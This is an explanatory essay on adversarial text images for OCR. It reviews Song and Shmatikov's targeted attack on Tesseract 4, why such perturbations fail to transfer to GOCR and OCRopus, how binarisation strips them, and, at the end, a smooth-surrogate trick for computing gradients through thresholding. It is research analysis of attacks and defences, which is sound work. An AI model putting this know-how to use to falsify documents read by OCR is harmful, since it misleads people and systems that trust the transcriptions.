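# Why adversarial text images made for one OCR engine often fail on another

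## How OCR engines read a page, and what it means for a perturbation to transfer

Optical character recognition (OCR) converts an image of text, such as a scanned letter or a photographed sign, into characters that a computer can store and search. An OCR engine consists of the steps that prepare the image, the model that recognises the writing, and the decoding step that chooses one output text. Data entry and number-plate recognition depend on such engines, and often nobody checks the output against the image.

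An adversarial text image takes advantage of that. A person sees an ordinary page, but the engine outputs different text because someone has computed small pixel changes to mislead it. Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, made such images for Tesseract 4, a widely used open-source engine. They reported, with reasons but no counts, that the images did not work on three other engines: GOCR, the older version of Tesseract, and OCRopus. In image classification, by contrast, an image made to mislead one classifier often misleads another. To understand why OCR might differ, it helps to know how an engine processes a page before recognition and why adversarial images transfer between models at all.

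### One line of text, from scan to output

An OCR engine starts with layout analysis, which finds the blocks of the image that hold text. If the page was scanned crooked, deskewing rotates it until its lines run level. Segmentation then cuts each block into strips of one line each. The engine resizes and normalises each strip to match the size and brightness range of the lines used to train the recognition model. Some engines also binarise, which means they compare each grey pixel with a threshold and turn it pure black or pure white. The recognition model receives its input only after these steps. In a neural engine, the model outputs a table of probabilities, from which a decoder picks one text. The engine then joins the decoded lines into a page.

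Engines preprocess a page before recognizing its text, and they differ in which steps they include and in what order. A human reader would barely notice these steps because the letters stay legible, but they can easily disrupt fine pixel changes. Rotating a page by half a degree, or resizing a line to another height, replaces each pixel with a blend of its neighbours. Starting the crop around a line two pixels higher shifts the whole line within its strip.

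Recognition models fall into two families. A character-based engine splits each line of text into single-character images, and a classifier labels these one at a time. An end-to-end engine recognizes the line without first splitting it into characters.

| | Character-based engine | End-to-end engine |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the model | One character | A whole line or page |
| Features | Hand-made: strokes, closed loops, directions, crossings | The network's own, from training |
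| Recogniser | A simple classifier, such as nearest neighbours (the label of the most similar stored examples) | A deep neural network that outputs a sequence |
| Effect of a bad cut between letters | Severe | None, as there are no such cuts |
| Examples | GOCR, older Tesseract | Tesseract 4, OCRopus |

### How a network outputs "cat" without knowing where the letters are

The training data for an end-to-end engine pair each line image with its text but don't mark where each letter lies. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) is a way to train and decode a network without that information. The network divides the line from left to right into M positions. At each position, it outputs a probability for every character in its alphabet and for a "blank", which stands for no character. M must be at least the number of characters in the text.

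Take the word "cat" and six positions. One way to spell it is the alignment [c, a, a, blank, t, t]. Merge neighbouring repeats, delete the blank, and "cat" remains. The alignment [blank, c, a, t, t, blank] collapses to the same word, and so do others, 84 in all. CTC multiplies the probabilities along each alignment and adds up the products:

p(t | x) = Σ over all valid alignments a of y¹(a¹) · y²(a²) · … · yᴹ(aᴹ)

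Here x is the image, t is the text, and yⁱ(aⁱ) is the probability the network gives at position i to the symbol that alignment a places there. The training loss, −log p(t | x), is close to zero when the network gives the correct text a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

Summing over alignments matters for decoding too. If the blank has probability 0.6 and "a" has probability 0.4 at each of two positions, a greedy decoder takes the most likely symbol at each position, gets two blanks, and outputs nothing. That outcome has probability 0.36. But three alignments spell "a" (a then a, a then blank, blank then a), and their probabilities add up to 0.16 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.64. Beam search can find this more probable text because it keeps several likely alignments at each position and adds up the probabilities of those that collapse to the same text.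 Tesseract 4 decodes this way.

The CTC loss is useful to an attacker because it varies smoothly with the pixels. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss on fixed images, whereas an attack keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image. The attacker computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel brightens, and changes the pixels accordingly, usually over many small steps. The attacker doesn't have to decide in advance which pixels belong to which letter, because the sum over alignments covers every possibility.

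### Attacks, distances and access

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, computed to make a model err, that leaves the text readable to a person. If x is the clean image and x′ the altered one, the perturbation is δ = x′ − x. Song and Shmatikov measure its size by L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, changing a hundred pixels by 0.3 each gives an L2 distance of 3, and so does changing four pixels by 1.5 each. Faint changes to many pixels can therefore have the same L2 distance as large changes to a few, though an engine that binarises may well erase the faint changes and keep the large ones. Much of the work on classifiers instead caps the largest change to any single pixel, say at 4 or 16 of the 255 brightness steps.

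Let f denote the engine and t the true text. An untargeted attack succeeds if the engine outputs any wrong text, so that f(x′) ≠ t. A targeted attack succeeds only if f(x′) = t′, where t′ is the exact text the attacker chose. The attacker raises the loss on t in an untargeted attack and lowers the loss on t′ in a targeted one, keeping the distance small in both cases. The two goals differ more in OCR than in most image tasks because an untargeted attack may well produce gibberish, and a person reading an invoice is more likely to question a garbled total than a wrong but plausible one.

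Attackers also differ in what they know. With white-box access, they have the engine's code and parameters and can compute gradients directly. With black-box access, they can at most submit images and look at the outputs. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, adds a grey-box case in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) divides black-box attacks by whether the attacker may query the target. In a query-based attack, the attacker uses each output to improve the image. A transfer-based attacker instead computes the perturbation on a surrogate, a model they control, and hopes it works on the target without ever querying it.

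The source engine is the one the attacker uses to compute the perturbation, and the receiving engine is the one that then gets the same image. A perturbation transfers if it causes an error on the receiving engine too. For a targeted attack, it also matters which error occurs, because the receiving engine may well misread the image without producing the text the attacker chose.

### Two places where transfer can fail

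We can write an engine's output on an image x as g(P(x)), where P is the preprocessing and g is the recogniser together with its decoder. The source engine uses P₁ and g₁, and the receiving engine uses P₂ and g₂. The attacker has tuned an image x′ so that g₁(P₁(x′)) is wrong. The attack transfers if g₂(P₂(x′)) is also wrong.

Transfer can fail in the preprocessing step, P₂. If P₂ maps the clean image x and the altered image x′ to the same result, so that P₂(x′) = P₂(x), the recogniser gets identical input and its output cannot change, however vulnerable it is. P₂ may also pass on a damaged version of the perturbation, with its pixels averaged together or shifted because the engine cuts the lines differently.

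It can also fail in g₂. The perturbation arrives intact, but it exploits a weakness that the receiving recogniser does not have.

A perturbation can fail to transfer because the receiving engine's preprocessing removes it or because the recogniser is unaffected by it. Anyone with the engine's code can tell which happened by comparing P₂(x′) with P₂(x) before recognition starts. Someone who sees only the output text can't, because the transcription is correct either way. The attacker needs a perturbation that survives P₂ in the first case and a better surrogate for g₂ in the second. Song and Shmatikov argue that preprocessing is standard enough across many systems for an attacker to reconstruct it easily. That may be true if the attacker knows which engine will receive the image, but two engines can still preprocess an image differently, and Song and Shmatikov attribute their own failed transfers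 to such differences.

Preprocessing can also help an attacker. Layout analysis and segmentation make yes-or-no decisions about where text begins and ends, and a perturbation that flips one may garble a line that the recogniser would have read correctly. This is more promising for untargeted attacks than for targeted ones.

### Why perturbations carry over between image classifiers

Most of the evidence on transfer comes from image classifiers, networks that give one label, such as "ostrich", to a whole picture. P hardly varies in these experiments, so their results are mostly about g. The picture arrives already framed, and preprocessing consists of resizing, cropping and rescaling the brightness. Experimenters may also remove any differences in these steps. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, noticed that some of their networks took pixel values from −1 to 1 and others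 from 0 to 255, so a change of 1 unit on the first scale equalled a change of about 128 on the second. They built the rescaling into every network that lacked it before comparing them.

Song and Shmatikov trace the basic finding to two studies from 2016, one by Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, the other by Liu, Chen, Liu and Song: adversarial images made for one classifier can also fool others. The usual explanation runs through gradients. Suppose the attacker moves the image a small distance ε in the direction in which the source model's loss rises fastest. To a first approximation, the receiving model's loss then changes by

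ε · (length of the receiving model's gradient) · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. If the gradients are perpendicular, nothing happens. If they are partly aligned, the loss rises on both models, and a larger ε can make up for a poor angle until the changes become visible. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, cite a definition by Demontis and colleagues with the same two ingredients, the size of the receiving model's gradient and its alignment with the surrogate's. It adds a third, the variance of the loss landscape on which the attacker optimises. They also cite an estimate by Tramèr and colleagues that the directions which transfer can span a space of about 25 dimensions. The more dimensions such a space has, the likelier it is that the spaces of two models overlap.

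Jalwana and colleagues argue that separately trained networks can have aligned gradients because models that learn the same data well form similar internal representations, even when their parameters differ, and that a similar architecture strengthens the effect. This is a reason to distrust many published transfer rates, since most of the methods they list had been tested between models with overlapping training data and the same labels, which a real attacker could not count on. They trained surrogates independently on about two million images gathered from the web. With surrogates that had learned only to tell one class from everything else, the average accuracy drop on the receiving models was between 10.66% and 20.51%, depending on how they generated the perturbations. Two OCR engines from different developers are closer to this stricter setting than to the usual one.

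How well a perturbation transfers depends heavily on the pair of models. Awad and colleagues took 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, and changed each pixel by up to 16 brightness steps. When both networks had ordinary training, the receiving model classified an average of 32.88% of the altered images correctly. That is substantial transfer, but they had chosen an attack known to transfer well. They say that projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, which takes many small gradient steps, transfers poorly between convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image, and vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and relate them to one another. Perturbations could transfer strongly between closely related networks even with ordinary training, for instance from a small DenseNet to a larger one.

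*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports weak transfer between ordinarily trained classifiers in tests with plain PGD, so part of the disagreement may be due to the choice of attack. The two studies agree that perturbations transfer more readily between adversarially trained networks, whose training data includes attacked images. Awad and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 13.16% in that case. In their explanation, adversarial training makes a network rely less on local texture and more on the shapes of whole objects, which other networks also use.

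The divide between architectures also appears with a very different kind of perturbation. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that paints a few thin coloured bars over roughly 2% of a picture and finds their positions by querying the model, without using gradients. The altered pictures transferred moderately between related convolutional networks and less between convolutional networks and transformers. The transfer was untargeted and the bars are plainly visible, so these results don't show how often faint noise on a page of text would transfer. They do suggest that the divide isn't limited to gradient-based attacks.

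Similarities other than architecture also affect transfer. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) finds that transfer depends on how the source and receiving detectors are related, and that the relevant similarity changes with the attack. A shared backbone (the main body of the network) had the larger effect for one attack, while shared pretraining and training data had the larger effect for another. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reviews earlier explanations of failed transfer and finds that they all involve mismatched internal geometry. It also cites 2024 work in which image jailbreaks (pictures meant to make a model break its own rules) failed to transfer between certain vision-language models.

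A perturbation can also overfit the surrogate, the model used to make it. According to *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), a surrogate's gradient mixes a component that other models share with one specific to the surrogate, and earlier analysis places the specific component mostly in high frequencies, meaning variation from one pixel to the next. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues, 2026) reports results that look like overfitting. Ten steps of PGD cut the accuracy of the source network, VGG16, from 98% to about 1%, while a single large step cut it to about 18%. But the single step transferred better to a second network, AlexNet, cutting its accuracy from 90% to about 77%, while PGD cut it to about 83%.

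Hsain and colleagues' main experiment bears on character-based OCR because it tested whether perturbations computed on a neural network transfer to classifiers that use hand-made features. These classifiers receive only a histogram of edge directions for each small patch of the picture. With changes of at most 4 brightness steps per pixel, the single-step images still cut accuracy by 16.6% to 59.1% in relative terms. The upper figures deserve some caution because the experiment used one source network and one dataset of tiny photographs, had no repeated runs, and scored the classifiers on altered versions of the pictures they had trained on. The nearest-neighbour classifier got 54% of those pictures right before the attack but only 27% in cross-validation, so some of the loss may come from memorised answers that any disturbance would disrupt. Random noise of the same size would have been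 a useful comparison. Still, the result is evidence that hand-made features are not enough to stop transfer. The classifiers also received whole grey pictures, with no binarisation or cutting into characters, so P₂ could still be the reason when an attack fails on a character-based engine.

Targeted perturbations transfer less than untargeted ones, according to a 2016 study by Liu and colleagues that Song and Shmatikov cite. An untargeted attack only needs to raise the receiving model's loss on the right answer, and any wrong answer will do. A targeted attack has to make the receiving model score one particular wrong answer above all others, so the same change to the image has to push both models toward the same error. Often it doesn't. Hsain and colleagues cite work by Waseda and others showing that a transferred image may lead different models to different mistakes. Targeting is harder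 even without transfer. When Gupta and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, with up to 10,000 queries per picture at the 2% setting, they got some wrong label for 98.4% of pictures and a randomly assigned target label for 43.0%.

In OCR the target is a string, and its length and every character have to be right. If each letter of an eight-letter word came out as intended 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole word would come out as intended only 43% of the time.

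## The 2018 attack on Tesseract 4

Song and Shmatikov ran a targeted attack on Tesseract 4.00 alpha, the newest version at the time, with full white-box access to everything from the preprocessing code to the decoder. They picked Tesseract partly because its developers had published both the network's design and its trained parameters.

The researchers computed the perturbations on a copy of Tesseract's recognition network rather than inside Tesseract itself. They built the copy in TensorFlow, a software library that calculates gradients automatically, and loaded the published parameters into it. This was easier because Tesseract describes its networks in a notation that TensorFlow code can also use. They then ran the images through the real Tesseract and scored its output. The images therefore had to cause errors in the copy and still work after Tesseract's own preprocessing, although the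 recogniser was the same in both programs.

### The network

The recognition network takes one line of text as a grey image. Tesseract's *Information specific to tessdata_best*, which lists the network for each language, gives an input height of 36 pixels for English and the same layer sizes as Song and Shmatikov. Four of the layers are long short-term memory (LSTM) layers, which go through a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory of earlier steps forward. For a line 300 pixels wide, the sizes work out like this:

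| Layer | What it does | Size of its output |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution, 16 filters of 3×3 pixels | Responds to small local patterns | 36 × 300 × 16 |
| Max pooling, 3×3 | Keeps the largest response in each block | 12 × 100 × 16 |
| LSTM, 64 units | Runs vertically through each column and keeps only its last output | 100 × 64 |
| LSTM, 96 units | Runs along the line, left to right | 100 × 96 |
| LSTM, 96 units | Runs along the line, right to left | 100 × 96 |
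| LSTM, 512 units | Runs along the line, left to right | 100 × 512 |
| Output, 111 units | Gives a probability for each symbol | 100 × 111 |

CTC sums its alignments over the 100 columns that remain after pooling. At each column, the network has 111 outputs, one for each of the 110 characters and one for the blank.

The attack depended on grey values reaching this network. Tesseract also makes a binarised copy of the page, but a contributor complains in Tesseract's *fix failure to OCR*, a proposed code change, that the network receives pixels from the original image instead. The code of version 4.0.0 is consistent with this complaint, since a function in Smith's *tesseractclass.h* (2008) returns the original image whenever its width matches that of the binarised copy. Otherwise, it falls back on the grey version and then the binarised one. The contributor considers this a bug that lowers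 accuracy on noisy pages, but it helps an attacker because changing a pixel from white to very light grey still changes the network's input.

### The objective

The attack starts from a clean image x and a target text t′, and searches for the image x′ that minimises

c · L_CTC(f(x′), t′) + ‖x − x′‖²

Here f(x′) means the network's table of probabilities, not the decoded text. The first term is the CTC loss on the target text. Because t′ is the text of the whole line, this loss also rises if the perturbation disturbs a word the attacker wanted to leave unchanged. The second term is the squared L2 distance, which keeps x′ close to the clean image.

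The constant c sets how heavily the loss counts relative to the squared distance. Song and Shmatikov used c = 20 for single words, so lowering the loss by 0.05 offsets an increase of 1 in the squared distance, such as a rise in L2 distance from 3 to about 3.16. They raised c for longer texts, to 200 in an experiment where they replaced most of the words.

Each pixel also has to stay between −1 (black) and 1 (white), and ordinary gradient descent can push it outside that range. Song and Shmatikov got around this with a change of variables that Carlini and Wagner had used on image classifiers. The optimiser adjusts an unrestricted number ω for each pixel, and the pixel's value is

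x′ = tanh(ω)

The tanh function turns any real number into one between −1 and 1, so every ω gives a valid pixel. (The formula as printed in the paper has an extra division by two. That would confine pixels to between −0.5 and 0.5 and make a white background impossible, so it is presumably a misprint.)

This objective favours the smallest perturbation that works on the source engine. Suppose the network gives the target text a probability of 0.95. With c = 20, the first term is about 1, so making the network completely certain would lower the objective by at most about 1. If that required increasing the distance from 3 to 3.5, the second term would rise by 3.25. The optimisation therefore tends to make the perturbation only as strong as the TensorFlow copy requires. This suits an attacker who knows which engine will receive the image, but it makes transfer less likely, because a step that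 weakens the perturbation only slightly may bring the correct text back.

### Turning words into their opposites

For the main experiment, Song and Shmatikov took 120 pairs of antonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database that records how words relate in meaning. They kept only pairs with similar spellings, allowing at most two single-letter edits for words of up to five letters, three for words of six to nine, and four for longer ones. "Hire" became "fire", "glad" became "sad", and "ascend" became "descend". They showed the same preference for characters that look alike in a number plate example, where meaning doesn't matter, by getting a plate recogniser to output YPF-881 for YRE-991.

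They rendered each word in 16 fonts and ran 1,000 optimisation steps per image with a step size of 0.01. An attack counted as successful only if Tesseract output the exact antonym. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| | Regular | Bold | Italic | Bold italic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arial | 94.17 | 96.67 | 94.17 | 95.00 |
| Courier | 79.17 | 96.67 | 93.33 | 93.33 |
| Georgia | 91.67 | 94.17 | 95.00 | 92.50 |
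| Times New Roman | 88.33 | 91.67 | 90.00 | 96.67 |

The attack's success rate averaged about 93% across all fonts. The mean L2 distance was about 3, ranging from 2.73 in regular Courier to 3.36 in bold Courier. In every font, Tesseract read at least 96.67% of the words in the clean images correctly, so ordinary misreadings explain almost none of these results.

Song and Shmatikov don't explain why regular Courier stands out. Tesseract output text for all 120 of the Courier images, but in 25 cases the text was not the antonym. It may have been the correct word or some third word, and the published figures don't separate the two for any font. The success rates are for a targeted attack, which counts only the antonym as a success, so Tesseract must have output wrong text at least that often.

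The choice of targets also limits what we can conclude from the success rates. A high rate for "hire" and "fire" doesn't measure how often the attack could turn "hire" into "postpone". Song and Shmatikov acknowledge that their targets had to look somewhat like the original, and they contrast this with attacks on speech recognition from the same period, in which the attacker could choose any output.

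To attack whole documents, Song and Shmatikov re-rendered emails from the published Hillary Clinton corpus and replaced only the lines that contained the words they wanted to change. They computed a new perturbation each time, because the same word needs a different one when the surrounding text is different. In one email Tesseract output a different date, time and signature. In another it output "decrease" for "increase" in two places, which reversed a statement about American troop numbers in Afghanistan.

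If a program rather than a person reads the OCR output, an attacker can succeed without producing the exact target text. Song and Shmatikov tested this with classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. They chose 250 reviews from each of two collections, all of which the classifiers had labelled correctly, and computed images meant to make Tesseract replace a few influential words. On the IMDB reviews, Tesseract's output matched the target 88.7% of the time, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. On the Rotten Tomatoes reviews, the match was 92% and accuracy fell to 5%. One altered review came out with "a whole lot of junk" in place of "a whole lot of fun", alongside phrases that made no sense, and the classifier still gave the answer the attacker wanted. An attacker with this kind of goal could presumably tolerate more errors from another OCR engine than one who needs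 a particular date on an invoice, but Song and Shmatikov did not test this.

### How much noise Tesseract accepts

An attacker whose image fails can usually make the perturbation stronger, but this soon stops working with Tesseract because the engine rejects noisy images and outputs nothing. In the word experiment, Tesseract rejected at most one image out of 120 in any font, but the optimiser had kept those perturbations small. On a separate set of 500 word images, Song and Shmatikov found that the rejection rate rose as the L2 distance increased.

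The L2 distance at which Tesseract rejects an altered image varies. It rejected an altered image of the word "implicitly" at a distance of 2.34, less than the average for the successful attacks. L2 distance doesn't reflect where the changes fall or whether they look like specks of dirt. Song and Shmatikov don't identify the step in Tesseract that causes a rejection, which makes it hard to predict which images will pass.

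*Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (2020) reports that a later version, Tesseract 4.1.1, also returned no word for some heavily altered images. That experiment used pure black-and-white pictures of 100 four-letter words, all of which Tesseract had read correctly beforehand. Flipping a single pixel made Tesseract output a different English word for about half of them. On the scale from −1 to 1, one flipped pixel is an L2 distance of 2, which is within the distances that Song and Shmatikov used. The task was easier in one respect, since any other dictionary word counted as a success and short words resemble many others. Still, Tesseract's errors clearly don't depend on the faint grey noise that Song and Shmatikov's method tends to produce.

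Song and Shmatikov faced the tightest constraints when they tried to make an attack survive printing and scanning. Both steps blur and rescale an image, so a perturbation has to be larger to survive, but a larger perturbation makes rejection more likely. They applied different amounts of scaling to the image during optimisation, a technique from earlier work on physical attacks, and reduced the CTC loss to a very small value so that the network would assign the target a high probability. After they printed the result on A4 paper and scanned it at 72 dots per inch, Tesseract read "superiority" as "inferiority". The L2 distance was 14.3, about five times that of the digital version, and the word looked dirty.

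"Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images" shows one example that still worked after being printed and scanned. It reports that some others did too, but gives no success rate. The result is still informative about transfer because the recogniser stayed the same. Printing and scanning changed only how the image reached it, yet the attack needed a much larger perturbation. A different OCR engine may change both the recogniser and how the image reaches it. If that engine also rejects noisy images, the attacker can't rely on a larger perturbation to make up for either change.

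Song and Shmatikov point out that attackers have more room to alter the input to speech recognition systems. Developers design those systems to transcribe recordings made in noisy surroundings, even ones with squeaks and hiss. Tesseract's developers trained it on computer-rendered text, and it tolerates little noise. This low tolerance gives some protection against attacks, but it also makes the engine work less well for honest users with poor scans.

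### What Song and Shmatikov report about other engines

The claim that the images do not transfer appears in a few paragraphs on the paper's limitations and, more briefly, in the conclusion. It covers two kinds of engine.

Song and Shmatikov write that their examples "do not transfer" to the character-based engines, GOCR and the older Tesseract, because the processing is very different. They point out that these engines cut the text into single characters during preprocessing and recognize them with a classifier that is not a recurrent network. Either difference might be enough by itself to prevent transfer.

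They also write that the images do not transfer to other end-to-end engines, because those engines preprocess their input differently. Their only example is OCRopus. It also uses a recurrent network, but it binarises the image first, which they say destroys almost the entire perturbation. Tesseract's developer notes give this explanation some indirect support. Tesseract 4's network originated in OCRopus's LSTM code, although its developers completely redesigned it in another programming language. If two related recognisers respond differently to the same image, preprocessing is a reasonable first place to look. But related code does not guarantee shared weaknesses, because a network's response also depends on its parameters, and the two engines had different ones.

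Song and Shmatikov report these results only in prose, without giving success rates for the three receiving engines or the number of images tried on each. They also don't say what counted as a failure. The images were all targeted, so "do not transfer" might mean that GOCR read "superiority" correctly, that it output garbled letters instead of "inferiority", or that it output nothing. The first outcome would mean the perturbation had no effect, while the second would be a successful untargeted attack.

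They also ran no experiment that isolates the causes they propose. One could test the explanation for OCRopus by binarising the altered images as OCRopus does and giving them to Tesseract 4. If Tesseract then output the correct words, binarisation alone would be enough to stop the attack, regardless of the recogniser. One could also skip binarisation in OCRopus and feed the grey line to its network. If the attack still failed, that would point to the recogniser, although the network was trained on binarised lines and might misread grey ones for unrelated reasons. The older Tesseract would need a different test, in which its character classifier receives correctly separated letters from the altered image, so that separation errors can't affect the result.

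Another reason to read the claim narrowly is that Song and Shmatikov tried images they had optimised for Tesseract 4 alone, with a penalty on stronger perturbations. They describe no attempt to build binarisation into the optimisation or to attack several engines at once. Because the images were not designed to transfer, the result is weaker evidence about an attacker who sets out to fool OCRopus and uses Tesseract only as a surrogate.

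Song and Shmatikov leave the question of whether a targeted image can work across OCR models at all to future work.

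## From Tesseract 4 to OCRopus: what binarisation removes

Of the three engines on which the 2018 images failed, OCRopus is the most similar to Tesseract 4. Both pass whole lines to a recurrent network, so cutting lines into characters can't explain the failure. Song and Shmatikov blame binarisation, which reduces each 8-bit grey value to a single bit. They don't measure how much of a perturbation this removes, but we can estimate it from the size of their perturbations and how thresholds work.

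### How an engine chooses a threshold

An 8-bit image stores the brightness of each pixel as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and binarisation turns the pixels below a threshold T black. *Grayscale Mapping and Binarization* (2010), a guide to the image-processing library Leptonica, presents two standard ways of choosing T. Otsu's global method uses one threshold for the whole image, while Sauvola's method is local.

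Otsu's method assumes that the pixels form two groups, ink and paper. For every possible T, it computes the share of pixels below the threshold (w₀), the share above it (w₁), and the average brightness of each group (m₀ and m₁). It then picks the T that maximises

w₀ · w₁ · (m₁ − m₀)²

This favours a split between two groups that differ greatly in brightness. The best threshold is about halfway between the two groups' average brightness, so it is close to 128 on a clean page with ink near 0 and paper near 255.

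A global threshold works badly when a shadow falls across the page, because paper in the shadow can be darker than faded ink elsewhere. Sauvola's method computes a separate threshold for each pixel from a small window around it:

T = m · (1 − k · (1 − s/128))

Here m is the average brightness in the window, s is the standard deviation (a measure of contrast), and k is a constant that the user sets. On blank paper, s is close to zero and T is well below m, so faint stains turn white. With k = 0.34, T is about 168 on pure white paper and rises to about 190 if a fifth of the window is ink.

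### What OCRopus does to a page first

OCRopus prepares pages with nlbin, a method Thomas Breuel developed for it. *Non-linear grayscale normalization for layout analyse and/or text recognition*, a draft code change for Tesseract on GitHub, describes nlbin as a non-linear normalisation of grey values, optionally followed by binarisation.

The normalisation may damage a perturbation before any threshold applies. According to *Grayscale Mapping and Binarization*, the basic way to adapt grey values locally is to determine the background brightness around each point and map the pixels accordingly. If the paper in one corner of a scan has a value of 230, a normalisation that maps 230 to pure white and cuts off anything brighter also turns a pixel of 240 white, which erases the difference between them. If nlbin works this way, the OCRopus network would not receive the attacker's original grey values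 even with binarisation turned off.

### The fate of a faint perturbation

Suppose the threshold is 128 and the attack has changed three pixels slightly:

| Pixel | Clean value | Value after the attack | Clean value, binarised | Attacked value, binarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 255 | 215 | 255 | 255 |
| Ink | 0 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Edge of a letter | 140 | 120 | 255 | 0 |

Binarisation returns the paper and ink pixels to their original values. If it did the same for every altered pixel, the OCRopus network would receive the clean line.

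To get past the threshold, the attacker has to make larger changes, which quickly increase the L2 distance. Song and Shmatikov don't say which brightness scale they used to calculate their reported distances. The following estimate assumes they used the same scale as their optimiser, which runs from −1 (black) to 1 (white), with mid-grey at 0. Moving a pure white or pure black pixel just past mid-grey then adds at least 1 to the squared distance. An L2 distance of 3, about the average in the word experiment, has a square of 9, so it allows about nine such flips. The averages for individual fonts, from 2.73 to 3.36, allow between seven and eleven. On a scale from 0 to 1, each flip would add only a quarter as much, and a distance of 3 would allow 36.

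The attacker could also make many faint changes within the same distance. Changing a pixel by 40 of the 255 brightness steps adds about 0.1 to the squared distance, so a distance of 3 allows about 91 such changes. A threshold of 128 would undo all of them if they were on pure white paper or solid ink.

The attack's penalty on pixel changes favours faint ones. The penalty is the same for changing one pixel by 1 as for changing a hundred pixels by 0.1 each. But if the network's response to small changes is roughly proportional to their size, and the hundred pixels affect it about equally, the second option has ten times the effect. Tesseract's network accepts grey values, so nothing in the attack pushes the optimiser towards a few strong changes. Song and Shmatikov report that their perturbations affect only a tiny fraction of an image's pixels, but that is mostly because they attack a few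 words in a larger document, and the fraction doesn't measure how strongly they changed each pixel.

Edge pixels are an exception. Programs that draw smooth letters give the pixels along the outline intermediate grey values. An edge pixel at 140 only has to darken by 13 brightness steps to fall below 128, which adds about 0.01 to the squared distance, a hundredth of what flipping a white pixel adds. A faint perturbation may therefore flip some edge pixels by accident, making a stroke slightly thicker or thinner. Song and Shmatikov write that binarisation destroys "almost the entire" perturbation, which is consistent with a few such changes surviving.

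A local threshold changes how much a pixel's brightness must shift to turn it black or white. In the earlier Sauvola example, where a fifth of the window was ink and T was about 190, a white pixel has to lose only 66 brightness steps to turn black. An L2 distance of 3 is then enough to add about 33 black specks near the text instead of nine. Erasing ink takes a larger change, because a black pixel has to gain 190 steps, so the same distance is enough to erase only four specks of ink. Two engines that both binarise can therefore keep different parts of the same perturbation.

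### A comparison inside Tesseract

A problem a Tesseract contributor encountered in 2023 gives some evidence about the effect of binarisation when the recogniser stays the same. Tesseract uses a binary copy of the page to find the lines of text. Thresholding removes most of a faint perturbation from this copy, so Tesseract is likely to find the lines in their usual places, but the network still receives the full perturbation from the original pixels.

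The contributor, Ger Hobbelt, was investigating why Tesseract had failed to read the number "11" in a wildlife camera picture. In his code change for Tesseract, he attributes the failure to nearly invisible background noise far from the characters. He compares the picture to "adversarial input" because the engine gave badly wrong text with high certainty. He reports that the problem went away when he gave the network binarised pixels, in a copy of Tesseract that he had also modified in other ways. One image with accidental noise is weak evidence of how often binarisation would stop a deliberate attack. But the network stayed the same when he switched to binarised pixels, so this tests binarisation more directly than a comparison between Tesseract and OCRopus does.

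Binarising can also make ordinary scans harder to read. Stefan Weil, a Tesseract developer, tried Hobbelt's change on a grey newspaper scan and found that Tesseract read some lines better and others worse. He replied that Tesseract gives the network the original image on purpose, since training should ideally have taught the network to handle noise and to read grey images better than binary ones. Hobbelt then accepted that the behaviour was intentional, having found that the code allows for colour and grey input.

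The function that chooses the network's input is the same in version 5.3.3, from October 2023. According to the comment above it in Smith's file, the function returns the image with the best available resolution and, as a second priority, the best bit depth. The same comment appears in a beta of Tesseract 4.0.0, which is closer to the alpha version that Song and Shmatikov attacked.

However, a reviewer of the GitHub draft points out that if a program tells Tesseract to read only a rectangle of the page, the network receives the grey copy or even the binary one. The same altered image could therefore succeed in one program and fail in another that uses the same version of Tesseract. Users can also binarise their scans before submitting them, which makes the original and the binary copy identical, so a faint perturbation is mostly gone before Tesseract starts.

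Changing Tesseract's own thresholding method doesn't offer the same protection, because thresholding mainly affects layout analysis. As long as the network reads the original pixels, the choice between Otsu and Sauvola doesn't change the perturbation in its input. According to Tesseract's release notes, version 5.0.0, released in November 2021, added two methods to the existing global Otsu threshold: Sauvola's method and adaptive Otsu, which divides the page into tiles and computes a threshold for each. In version 5.3.3, the size of the tiles and of Sauvola's windows depends on the resolution recorded for the image, so two files with identical pixels but different recorded resolutions can produce different binary copies.

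### Why a threshold blocks gradients, and how an attacker gets around it

An attacker with white-box access to OCRopus could compute new adversarial images directly against it. The method used on Tesseract would not work unmodified, because the thresholding step in binarisation provides no useful gradient.

Let b(v) be the binarised value of a pixel with brightness v, so that b is 0 below T and 1 from T upwards. By the chain rule, the loss L changes with the pixel's brightness at the rate

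dL/dv = (dL/db) · (db/dv)

The function b is flat on both sides of T, so db/dv is zero for every pixel that isn't exactly at the threshold. The product is therefore also zero, however much flipping a pixel would change the network's output. The only gradient left comes from the distance term in the objective, which is already at its minimum on the clean image, so the optimiser stays where it started.

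This can make an engine look more robust than it is. A flipped pixel still changes the loss, but the gradient gives no warning of it. The attacker can keep the real threshold when computing the engine's output and replace it with a smooth curve when computing the gradient. One suitable curve is

σ(v) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(v − T)/w))

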